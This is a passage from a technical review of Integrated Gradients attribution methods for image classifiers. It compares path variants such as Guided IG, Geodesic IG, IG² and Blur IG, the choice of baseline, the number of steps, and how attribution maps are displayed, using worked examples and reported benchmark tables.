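Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, change the weights in the opposite direction. Their method, PS-IG, averages the IG maps from many baselines, each a random point on the straight path. A map that starts at point s uses only the gradients from s to the photograph, so it includes the gradient at α only when s is smaller than α. If all starting points are equally likely, this happens with probability α. PS-IG therefore gives the same result as IG with the gradient at α weighted by α, which rises from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the photograph. The scores add up to the output at the photograph minus the average output along the path, so PS-IG does not satisfy ordinary completeness.

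Kamalov and colleagues prove that these weights cut the variance of each score to a third of its value under IG. They assume that the gradient is a smooth signal plus random noise, and that the noise is equally strong everywhere on the path and uncorrelated between points. The variance is then proportional to the integral of the squared weight, which is 1 for IG and ⅓ for PS-IG.

PS-IG's weights shrink the signal as well as the noise, so a smaller variance doesn't make the map clearer. If the signal is constant along the path, PS-IG halves it but only reduces the noise's standard deviation to 58%, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by about 13%. If the signal is spread evenly over the first 28% of the path, where most of the change in the Inception-v3 logit occurs, PS-IG keeps only 14% of it, and the ratio falls to about a quarter of its value under IG.

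The assumption of uncorrelated noise also matters. If the noise were identical along the path, PS-IG would halve both the noise and a constant signal, so the map would only become dimmer. If the noise had one sign on the first half of the path and the opposite sign on the second, it would cancel completely in IG but not in PS-IG, so PS-IG would have the higher variance. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients along the path tend to be correlated.

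The experiment in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* can't show whether the assumption of uncorrelated noise holds, because Kamalov and colleagues added uncorrelated noise themselves. In 1,000 trials on each of three functions of three variables, they found variance ratios of 0.334 to 0.339. These results confirm the theorem's arithmetic but provide no evidence about image networks.

### Which end of the path is noisier?

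Kamalov and colleagues say that PS-IG filters out noise that accumulates early on the path. Their own model doesn't support this, since its noise is equal everywhere on the path, and measurements on photographs suggest the opposite. Miglani and colleagues found the part next to the baseline more faithful and more stable. In an example from Walker and colleagues, the single gradient at 0.02 of the path was enough for a good map. PS-IG's weights average 0.14 before the Inception-v3 split and 0.64 after it, so they would increase the share of the later part, which did worse in the tests.

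The very beginning of the path may still be noisy. Myana and colleagues tracked the output along the path from a black baseline to each of 100 ImageNet photographs and found three segments: a flat start, a rapid rise and a saturated plateau. They describe the gradient spikes as noisier in the flat start and the plateau. But their plot shows how strongly each method concentrates its weights on a few pixels, not how much of each gradient is noise.

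The split at 90% can't isolate a flat start, because Left IG includes both the start and the rise. IDG does better than Left IG, as we would expect if the start were noisy, since IDG suppresses those steps and Left IG keeps them. But IDG also reweights the rise and samples it more densely, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

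## Does the straight path create high-scoring regions that another path would avoid?

Left IG, IDG and PS-IG keep the images on IG's straight path and change only their weights. Other methods replace the images. Many of these build on Kapishnikov and colleagues' claim that the straight path passes through regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients, and that a path adapted to the model could avoid those regions.

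### Large gradients at right angles to the path

At any image on the path, the gradient splits into a part that points along the path and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the path changes the output as the image moves. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the full gradient was an order of magnitude larger than the part along the path. If the factor is exactly ten, the part at right angles is 9.95 times as large as the part along the path.

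The larger part of the gradient, at right angles to the path, still affects the map. A pixel's contribution at each step is its gradient times its change in value. The contributions from this part sum to zero over all pixels, but each step can add large positive scores to some pixels and large negative scores to others.

If these scores varied at random from step to step, averaging 200 steps would shrink them by a factor of √200, or about 14. But for the house finch photograph, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at three points of the path with those at every other step, and found that they tended to correlate. Even a modest correlation of 0.25 between every pair of steps would leave the scores at about half their original size, however many steps were averaged.

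To illustrate the proposed cause, suppose that image B is on the path and that two very similar images, C and D, get class probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. If C and D are 0.1 apart, the output rises between them at an average rate of 9, so the gradient near B must be steep. The output may still be level along the path, because the steep change can run across the path rather than along it.

Neither symptom proves that the scores are wrong, because the linear model with 50,176 random weights has both. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the correlation between steps is perfect, and the full gradient is typically 224 times as large as its component along the path. Its scores are still correct, and any other path would give the same ones. A path can cause errors only where the scores depend on which path is used.

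### How Guided IG chooses its path

Kapishnikov and colleagues measure the noise on a path by adding up the absolute size of every contribution, before any of them can cancel:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha$$

Here γ(α) is the image at fraction α of the path, and γᵢ is the value of pixel i in it. The smallest possible total is the size of the change in output. Finding the best path would require knowing F at every possible image, so Guided IG makes the cheapest move available at each step:

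1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add each one's change times its gradient to its score.
4. If they all arrive before the step has covered its share of the total distance, pick the next 10% from the same gradient and carry on.
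5. Repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Distance here is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and with 200 steps, each step covers 1/200 of the total. Partway along the path, the pixels the model responded to weakly are at full brightness, while those it responded to strongly are still dark.

A model with two pixels shows how this can remove a false positive. Both pixels go from 0 to 1, and

$$F = x_1 + 4x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2$$

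The second pixel affects the output only while x₁ is between 0 and 1, so setting x₂ to 0 in the input image doesn't change the output. But on the straight path, the gradient with respect to x₂ is 4α(1 − α), which averages ⅔, so IG gives x₂ a score of ⅔ and x₁ only ⅓. Guided IG starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so it moves x₂ first. The gradient with respect to x₂ stays at zero because x₁ is still 0. The whole change in output then happens while x₁ moves alone, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

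Guided IG keeps completeness and the dummy property, which hold on any path. It needs as many gradient computations as IG, but it can't run them in parallel for one image, because each step depends on the one before. Salek and Enguehard timed it at about 5 seconds per photograph, compared with 1 second for IG.

### Anchor points

An unconstrained path can pass through images unlike any in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore penalize distance from the straight line in their objective. In practice, they approximate this penalty by making the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. With K anchors, Guided IG runs separately on each of the K + 1 segments and adds up the scores. More anchors bring the path and the map closer to IG's, but an anchor may lie in a region of steep gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as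 a default.

### What the closed-path test measures

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether Guided IG reduces noise, using a method that didn't require people to say where the object is. They computed scores along closed paths, which start and end at the same image, and assumed that every pixel's true score on such a path is zero. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they used 50 paths that went through two random points and back to the photograph, then averaged the squared scores.

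| | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Guided IG | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Guided IG's error is roughly a fifth to a quarter of IG's on the first two networks and a little over a quarter on ResNet. Taking square roots for ResNet gives a typical leftover score of about 0.0008 for IG and 0.0004 for Guided IG.

The test detects only interactions between pixels. Suppose the model is additive, meaning that F is a sum of functions fᵢ(xᵢ) of one pixel each. Pixel i's score on any path is then

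$$\int_0^1 f_i'(\gamma_i)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = f_i(\gamma_i(1)) - f_i(\gamma_i(0))$$

In an additive model, a pixel's score over a round trip is zero whatever route the path takes, because the pixel ends at the value where it began. Such a model can therefore pass a round-trip test perfectly and still produce thousands of scattered, offsetting scores on the path from a black image to a photograph.

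With two interacting pixels, Green's theorem gives the leftover score. For an anticlockwise loop that encloses a region A, it is

$$\text{score of } x_1 = -\iint_A \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\; dx_1\,dx_2$$

The second derivative measures how much one pixel changes the effect of the other. For x₁ · x₂ it equals 1, so the earlier triangular loop, which encloses an area of ½, gives x₁ an attribution of −0.5. The error can therefore be low because the pixels interact weakly in the regions the path crosses, because contributions of opposite sign cancel, or because the loop encloses little area.

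A low error doesn't show that the scores are on the right pixels either. A method that gave every pixel an equal share of the change in output would produce a uniform grey map, yet it would satisfy completeness on each leg of the trip, and its scores would add up to exactly zero over the whole trip. The error also isn't scaled to the size of the attributions, so methods with generally smaller scores have an advantage.

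The results are still evidence that IG's scores on real networks depend on the path, since an additive network would have left no error.

### Better agreement with outlines, except on retinas

Kapishnikov and colleagues also compared the maps with regions that people had marked. They measured the probability that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. All the path methods started from a black baseline. The edge detector in the last column scores a pixel by its contrast with its neighbours and does not use the network.

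| | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 | 0.611 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.611 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.606 |
| Retinas, Inception | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 | 0.643 |

Guided IG matches the marked regions better than IG does on all four sets of ordinary photographs. IG is only slightly better than the edge detector on ImageNet, and it is worse on Open Images. The marked regions are an imperfect test because a network may use pixels outside the object, but a map that matches them less well than an edge detector does is still hard to defend.

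On 165 retinal photographs, IG scores 0.833. Guided IG scores 0.619 without anchors, which is below the edge detector, and 0.863 with 20 anchors. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude only that the method seems to rely on anchors for these images. One possible reason is that the network's gradients mean little on a partly filled-in image of a retina, where the pixels the network is sensitive to are still black.

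Anchors also matter on photographs when the test uses the model's own response. In an insertion test on Open Images with a black and a white baseline, Guided IG scored 0.634 without anchors and 0.734 with 40, compared with 0.694 for IG. Using no anchors gave the best agreement with outlines on ImageNet, but 40 anchors did at least as well as any other number on the insertion test, so the best path depends on which test is used.

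Averaging gives much of the same improvement without changing the path. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of a photograph and averages their maps. On ImageNet with Inception, it raises IG's score from 0.655 to 0.773, and that of Guided IG without anchors from 0.712 to 0.776. Kapishnikov and colleagues think SmoothGrad and Guided IG probably remove the same noise. With 20 anchors, Guided IG with SmoothGrad has a somewhat larger lead over IG with SmoothGrad, scoring 0.795.

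### A less favourable re-test

Myana and colleagues tested Guided IG again when they compared it with their own method, ERIG, using 200 steps and a black baseline. The table compares Guided IG with IG on two of their six networks. The accuracy curve shows how often the network is right as the test restores pixels to a blurred image. Overlap is the intersection over union with an object mask.

| | ResNet101: IG | ResNet101: Guided IG | MobileNetV4: IG | MobileNetV4: Guided IG |
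|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.395 | 0.381 | 0.169 | 0.356 |
| Accuracy curve (high is good) | 0.684 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.388 | 0.577 | 0.467 | 0.563 |
| Overlap (high is good) | 0.078 | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| Change under small alterations (low is good) | 0.687 | 0.372 | 0.902 | 0.551 |
| The same, relative to the map's size | 30.3 | 88.4 | 23.1 | 30.2 |

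Guided IG did worse than IG on deletion, the accuracy curve and overlap for all six networks. On insertion it did better for two, EfficientNet and MobileNetV4, more than doubling IG's score on both. It had less noise than IG on every network by the measure Myana and colleagues adapted. Its maps look cleaner, but they usually rank pixels less accurately by their importance to the network's output.

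The overlap result does not directly contradict the earlier localisation scores, because the earlier measure uses only the ranking of the pixels. Myana and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and apply fixed thresholds, so a map with a few very bright pixels covers little of the object and scores badly, even if it ranks the pixels well. The number of anchors may also account for some of the differences.

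Whether Guided IG is more stable than IG depends on how stability is measured. When the photograph is altered slightly, Guided IG's scores change less than IG's on all six networks. Relative to the size of the map and of the alteration, however, they change more on four of the six, so part of the improvement comes from Guided IG's smaller scores.

### Geodesic IG on photographs

Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic IG also steers the path away from steep gradients. Their theorem about No-Cancellation Completeness does not hold, but the paths may still be useful.

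For data with few dimensions, the method samples thousands of points, links each to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a length that grows with the size of the gradient along it. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest route from baseline to input. Images have too many dimensions for this, so an optimizer starts from the straight line and adjusts the images along it, balancing closeness to the line against avoiding large gradients. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would draw the path towards steep regions, but this is presumably a misprint because the paper's text describes the term as a penalty.

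Neither procedure finds the geodesics that the theory defines. Under the model-based distance, the straight path has zero length where the output is constant, so no other path can be shorter there. The practical versions penalize the whole gradient, including the part perpendicular to the path, which Kapishnikov and colleagues blame for the noise. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the paths for images are heuristic.

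They tested the image version on 100 photographs from Pascal VOC with a ConvNeXt network, masking the top 1% to 65% of pixels by absolute score. Higher is better on both measures in the table.

| | Drop in probability | Loss of log-odds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |
| IG | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
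| Random | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |

Geodesic IG scores clearly best, although Salek and Enguehard used one network and give no confidence intervals. Guided IG is slightly worse than IG here too, and in their purity test on two crescents of points it scored 0.361, well below IG's 0.487.

Steep gradients are probably not the whole problem, since Guided IG is also designed to avoid them but doesn't beat IG on these photographs. Geodesic IG may do better for another reason, such as being able to move a pixel outside the range between its baseline and final values. Guided IG only moves a pixel towards its final value, so with a black baseline it gives black pixels no attribution, just as IG does. Salek and Enguehard show a photograph of black jets for which IG gives almost all its attribution to the surroundings, while Geodesic IG highlights the jets.

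### IG² follows the steep directions

A path can also reduce cancellation by turning towards the gradient. Where the path and the gradient point the same way, each pixel's change has the same sign as its gradient, so all the contributions are positive. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses a path closer to this one.

Their method builds the path starting from the photograph being explained. At each step, it changes the pixels in the direction that most quickly brings the network's second-to-last-layer representation of the image closer to that of a reference photograph from another class. This usually also makes the original class score fall quickly, so the path leaves the saturated stretch early. The last image becomes the baseline, and the attribution scores are the path integral from that baseline back to the photograph. Each contribution is the product of two gradients, one of the class score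 and one of the distance to the reference, which gives the method its name.

On ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3, IG² scored well above the other path methods. Its localisation score was 0.805, compared with 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for IG, both with a black baseline. Its insertion score was 0.656, compared with 0.545 for Guided IG and 0.476 for IG.

These results don't isolate the effect of the path, because IG² also replaces the baseline. Zhuo and Ge tested the two changes separately on images of semiconductor wafers with manufacturing faults. With a straight path, switching from a black baseline to the one IG² generates raised localisation from 0.732 to 0.845, and using the IG² path as well raised it only to 0.849. On insertion, the new baseline raised the score from 0.829 to 0.842, and the path raised it further to 0.898. Guided IG's path with the IG² baseline scored 0.781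 on localisation, below the straight path. At least for wafers, the new baseline therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain in localisation, and the new path for most of the gain in insertion.

Zhuo and Ge build the path with the same kind of search that attackers use to make adversarial examples, but they don't keep the change to the image small. The map therefore shows how the network's output changes between the photograph and an artificial image, rather than between the photograph and a black image.

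### A random route to zero confidence

Henry, Ruget and colleagues drop both the reference and the baseline in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*. Their method, SIGMA, also starts at the photograph. At each step it randomly shifts every pixel up or down, runs the network on the result and on a second image with the opposite shifts, and moves in whichever direction lowers the class probability. It stops when the probability is below 1%. The published comparisons average seven runs.

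SIGMA scores pixels differently from a path integral. It rescales the gradients at each step so that they sum to the drop in probability:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k} g_{k,i}\;\frac{F_{k-1} - F_k}{\sum_j g_{k,j}}$$

Here g is the gradient at step k, and Fₖ is the class probability after that step. Rescaling makes the scores add up correctly, but the formula doesn't use how far each pixel moved. The formula itself can also create large scores that offset each other. If two pixels have gradients of 1 and −0.9 and the probability drops by 0.1, the denominator is 0.1, and the scores are 1 and −0.9. If the gradients sum to a negative number while the probability drops, every score has the opposite sign from its gradient.

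Henry and colleagues compared four methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an insertion test in which higher is better.

| | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Guided IG | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| IG² | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 | – |
| SIGMA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

IG beats Guided IG on three of the four networks. It also beats IG² on Inception-v3, where Zhuo and Ge found IG² far ahead. The two studies may have averaged over different numbers of reference photographs, and Zhuo and Ge note that the choice of reference class affects the map. Henry and colleagues left IG² out of the transformer test because it gave no meaningful maps there.

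The ranking of the methods changes again on specialized images. For lung nodules in CT scans, IG's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the radiologists' outline in 94% of cases, compared with 80% for Guided IG, 58% for SIGMA and 34% for IG². For banned items in X-rays of luggage, the figures were 58% for SIGMA, 53% for Guided IG, 23% for IG and 14% for IG².

### Paths through realistic images

Other methods are based on the idea that the problem is unfamiliar images on the path rather than steep gradients. A photograph at a tenth of its brightness is unlike most training images, and so is one of Guided IG's half-finished images. Denoising Diffusion Path (DDPath) uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Kim and colleagues write in their paper on Spectral IG that the diffusion model keeps the images on the path realistic. Manifold IG does this with a different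 generative model, and Manifold-Aligned Guided IG combines realistic images with Guided IG's way of choosing pixels.

These paths depend on a second network. Salek and Enguehard point out that Manifold IG gets its path from the generative model, not the classifier, so the path is the same for every classifier trained on the same data. The path may therefore still cross regions where a particular classifier has steep gradients.

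### Does avoiding steep gradients discard real signal?

Myana and colleagues object that Guided IG loses potentially informative signal along with the noise because it avoids steep gradients. Completeness limits this loss, since the scores still add up to the full change in output. In an additive model, every path gives the same scores, so nothing is lost. But when pixels interact, the path determines how much credit each one gets.

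Suppose F = x₁x₂ + 10x₁, and both pixels go from 0 to 1. IG splits the joint effect equally, so x₁ scores 10.5 and x₂ scores 0.5. Guided IG moves x₂ first because its gradient at the start is 0, while the gradient for x₁ is 10. Since x₁ is still 0, moving x₂ doesn't change the output. Guided IG then moves x₁, which scores 11. This leaves x₂ with a score of 0, even though setting it back to 0 lowers the output from 11 to 10.

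This example also shows that Guided IG breaks linearity. For x₁x₂ alone, Guided IG gives each pixel a score of 0.5 because the pixels have equal gradients and move together. For 10x₁ alone, it gives scores of 10 and 0. If Guided IG were linear, the scores for the sum of the two models would be 10.5 and 0.5.

Under the rule for letters and boxes, F = b(1 − x), when both objects are present, IG gives the letter b and the box x offsetting scores of +½ and −½. Guided IG moves the box first, when its gradient is zero, and then the letter, whose gradient is now zero because the box is there. Both scores and the noise objective are therefore zero. This removes the letter's false positive, but it also removes the score of the box, which decides the prediction.

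Pixels with small gradients generally move early, before the pixels they work with are bright enough for a joint effect to show, so the pixels with large gradients, which move late, collect most of that effect. This tends to concentrate the scores on fewer pixels even when the network relies on many pixels together, which would make the map look cleaner whether or not it was more accurate. This concentration may also help explain why Guided IG did worse than IG on deletion in all six networks that Myana and colleagues tested.

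## How do the baseline, the number of steps and the display change the map?

Two people who explain the same prediction with IG can get very different maps, even if both use the straight path. They may choose different baselines, use different numbers of steps, or display the scores differently.

### What a black baseline hides

IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's change from the baseline. With a black baseline and equal average gradients of 0.01, a pixel of intensity 0.1 scores 0.001 and a pixel of intensity 0.9 scores 0.009. A black pixel scores zero, even if the model uses it. If the baseline is white and the average gradients stay the same, the three pixels change by −0.9, −0.1 and −1, so they score −0.009, −0.001 and −0.01. The black pixel's score now has the largest magnitude, and a white pixel would score zero.

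IG gives almost no attribution to the black jets in Salek and Enguehard's photograph because the baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same problem in an image of a killer whale, where the IG map leaves out the black parts of the animal.

A score of zero is reasonable if the baseline colour stands for missing information, because a missing feature should get no credit, but black can carry information. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a collection of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network relied heavily on that corner, but a black baseline would force IG to give it a score of zero in every image of a 0.

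### Other baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several replacements for the black image. The maximum distance baseline sets each colour value to whichever end of its range is further away. Every value then changes by at least half the range, so none scores zero because it stayed the same. But this baseline is a harsh negative of the photograph and still contains a lot of information about it. A blurred copy represents missing detail more naturally, although pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change and tend to score low. A baseline can also be random noise, alone or added to the photograph.

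A random baseline can by itself make the map speckled. Suppose a linear model has the same weight, 0.01, on every pixel, and the photograph shows a uniform grey wall of intensity 0.5. If each baseline pixel is a random number between 0 and 1, the scores range from −0.005 to +0.005 and are as often negative as positive. The map is speckled even though every pixel has the same weight. Averaging the maps from 100 such baselines reduces the speckle to a tenth.

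Expected gradients, a method by Erion and others, extends this averaging to any collection of baselines, usually photographs from the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over random baselines x′ and random positions α on the path. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging as a remedy for blindness to one colour, but in a linear model it only changes which colour scores zero. A pixel's average score in such a model is its weight times its difference from the average baseline. Averaging over black and white baselines, or over many uniformly random images, therefore gives the same map as a mid-grey baseline, and mid-grey pixels score zero. If the baselines are noisy copies of the photograph, their average is roughly the photograph, so every pixel's average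 score is close to zero. A nonlinear model has different gradients on different paths, so a pixel can get a nonzero average score even if it matches the average baseline.

With a black baseline, the path also starts with images unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline "often pathological", partly for this reason, and contrasts it with a blurred baseline, from which the path can stay among realistic inputs. Using training photographs as baselines doesn't guarantee a realistic path, because, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, the images halfway between two photographs generally don't belong to the training distribution either.

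### Blur IG

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, avoid choosing a baseline colour by changing the path. Their method, Blur IG, starts with a version of the photograph so blurred that nothing is recognizable, and gradually sharpens it:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}\,\frac{dL_{\alpha,i}}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

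Here L with subscript α is the photograph blurred with strength α, and the second subscript denotes pixel i. The user still has to choose the strongest blur. The scores come from a path integral, so they add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for its most blurred version.

A pixel in an evenly coloured area changes only while the blur is wide enough to mix in colours from outside the area. Blur IG therefore tends to emphasize edges and texture. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and illustrate it with an image of a baboon. IG emphasizes the pink face when the baseline is a greyscale copy of the image and the light parts when the baseline is black, while Blur IG emphasizes the shape of the head and limbs.

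Xu and colleagues argue for blurring on the grounds that it removes features without adding any. Fading in from random noise can create light and dark spots that aren't in the photograph, and the network may respond to them. They blame such spots for scores outside the starfish in one example. Fading in from black creates no new spots, but it suppresses dark features.

Another test checked whether the network assigns blurred images to plausible alternative classes. For each photograph, it took the last wrong class that the network predicted before the path reached its end, and measured how far this class was from the correct one in a tree of related concepts. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline, a small advantage for Blur IG.

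### Comparing the baselines

Kapishnikov et al. and Xu et al. measured how well the maps match regions that people marked. The scores below are the probability that a pixel inside the region outranks one outside it. Kapishnikov et al. averaged over two random baselines, and Xu et al. over four.

| | IG, black | IG, black and white | IG, random | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Kapishnikov and colleagues) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.662 |
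| Open Images (Kapishnikov and colleagues) | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Retinas (Kapishnikov and colleagues) | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet (Xu and colleagues) | 0.710 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.738 |
| Retinas (Xu and colleagues) | 0.828 | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.831 |

Averaging over two random baselines raises IG's score from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet but lowers it from 0.833 to 0.791 on retinas. One possible reason for the drop is that retinal photographs often have a black surround, which gets zero attribution with a black baseline but not with a random one. In Xu and colleagues' results, random baselines make almost no difference on either kind of image. The two groups used different networks on ImageNet, so the benefit of a random baseline may depend on the network.

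Blur IG comes first in both of Xu and colleagues' rows, but it trails IG with random baselines on Kapishnikov and colleagues' ImageNet test. Its lead on retinal images also depends on the measure. In Xu and colleagues' results, IG with random baselines has a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.344 compared with 0.293 for Blur IG. On Open Images, IG still scores below the edge detector's 0.606 even with a different baseline.

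Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines using deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did just as well when the test replaced deleted pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a deletion test may favour baselines that resemble its replacement pixels. The researchers drew no conclusion about which baseline was best.

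*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the fill-in, the value that replaces deleted pixels, can determine which methods score best on a deletion test. For a linear model with zero as the fill-in, IG, gradient × input, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score. If random noise replaces the pixels, other methods are optimal. The fill-in also significantly affected tests of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. A deletion test that blackens pixels is therefore a poor way to show that black is the right baseline.

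### Baselines near the decision boundary

Some recent proposals choose the baseline to suit the question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a network that detects tumours in microscope slides of tissue. It argues that a zero baseline is unlike the network's usual inputs and that an average baseline is biased towards the more common class. For a slide with a tumour, it takes the baseline from slides without one, so the scores explain why the output differs between diseased and healthy tissue. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses several baselines and weights each one by a fitness score.

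*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a baseline within the data distribution and on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided between classes. In its example with two inputs, such a baseline gave only positive scores, while a baseline outside the data gave both positive and negative scores.

Geometry may explain part of this. Take F = 2x₁ − x₂ with a photograph at (1, 1), and let the boundary be where F is zero. From a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 2 and −1. From the nearest point on the boundary, (0.6, 1.2), they are 0.8 and 0.2. Moving from the photograph to that point changes each input in the direction that lowers F, so moving back changes each input in the direction that raises it. The scores no longer offset each other, although the model is the same. Raising x₂ still counts against the class, and its score is positive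 only because x₂ is lower in the photograph than in the baseline.

These alternatives have not displaced the black image. Myana and colleagues still described a black baseline and 200 steps as standard practice in 2026.

### Too few steps

An IG map also contains some numerical error because the number of steps is finite. The usual check is whether the scores satisfy completeness, but there is no fixed rule for how large a gap is acceptable. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest comparing the gap with the size of the output. They used 500 steps for their own maps.

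This check tests only the total of the pixel scores. On a saturated stretch, the total at each step is close to zero and easy to estimate, even if the gradients of individual pixels vary a lot. Errors in the scores of different pixels can then cancel, just as the scores themselves do.

A model with two pixels makes this clear:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + 5\,(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$$

Both pixels go from 0 to 1. At fraction α of the path, their gradients are ½ + 10α and ½ − 10α, which always add up to 1. If the sum uses the gradient at the end of each step, the scores are as follows.

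| Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | −9.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| 20 | 5.75 | −4.75 | 1 |
| 200 | 5.525 | −4.525 | 1 |
| Exact integral | 5.5 | −4.5 | 1 |

A single step passes the completeness check exactly but gives scores about twice as large as they should be. A better check is to double the number of steps and compare the maps pixel by pixel. In this example, going from 10 to 20 steps changes each score by 0.25 but not the total. Using the gradient at the middle of each step would give the exact scores here, because the gradients change at a constant rate.

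Adding steps brings the map closer to the exact integral, so it can remove only the scatter that comes from the approximation. The exact scores of 5.5 and −4.5 still offset each other. More steps also can't average out much of the noise if the gradients are correlated along the path, as Kapishnikov and colleagues found in their example. Expected gradients needs more samples than IG to reach the correct total, because it samples both baselines and positions on the path.

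### From scores to a picture

To draw the map, Sturmfels and colleagues add up each pixel's three colour scores and take the absolute value of the sum. They then cap the values at the 99th percentile, so that a few very large scores don't make everything else look dark.

Taking absolute values can make a patch look more important than its net effect. If four pixels score 3, −3, 2 and −1, their signed sum is 1, but their absolute values add up to 9. Dividing by the largest absolute value gives brightnesses of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.33, which hide the difference between positive and negative scores. Keeping only the positive scores gives a total of 5. If the signed scores are instead scaled so that the lowest is black and the highest is white, a pixel with a score of zero appears mid-grey.

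The map also depends on whether the software adds the colour channels before or after taking absolute values. A pixel with scores of 3 in red, −3 in green and 0 in blue gets a total of 0 if the software adds first, and 6 if it takes absolute values first.

Capping can make scatter more visible. Suppose the largest score is ten times the 99th percentile. Without a cap, 99% of the pixels have at most a tenth of full brightness. Capping the scores at the 99th percentile gives the top 1% (about 500 pixels in a 224-by-224 image) full brightness and makes the rest up to ten times brighter.

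A floor has the opposite effect. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) raises every value below the 80th percentile to a common lower bound before drawing the map. In a 224-by-224 image, this makes about 40,000 pixels look the same. If all the pixels had nearly equal positive scores, the floor would hide almost 80% of the total attribution and make a diffuse map look sparse.

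In the original IG paper, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the photograph's pixels by their attribution scores. This makes the map easier to recognize because the object's own colours and outlines show through, but it also mixes the explanation with the picture. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) showed only the scores because it compared maps of photographs that looked almost identical.

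### Maps of trained and random networks

The display was central to a dispute about whether IG maps depend on what a network has learned. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the absolute values of the scores before and after. For IG on handwritten digits, the rank correlation stayed close to 1.

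In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result to the use of a black baseline and absolute values. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so with a black baseline they score zero in every network. Taking absolute values then puts these pixels in a tie for last place in both rankings. With 80% of the pixels tied, the rank correlation is about 0.98 even when the remaining scores are unrelated.

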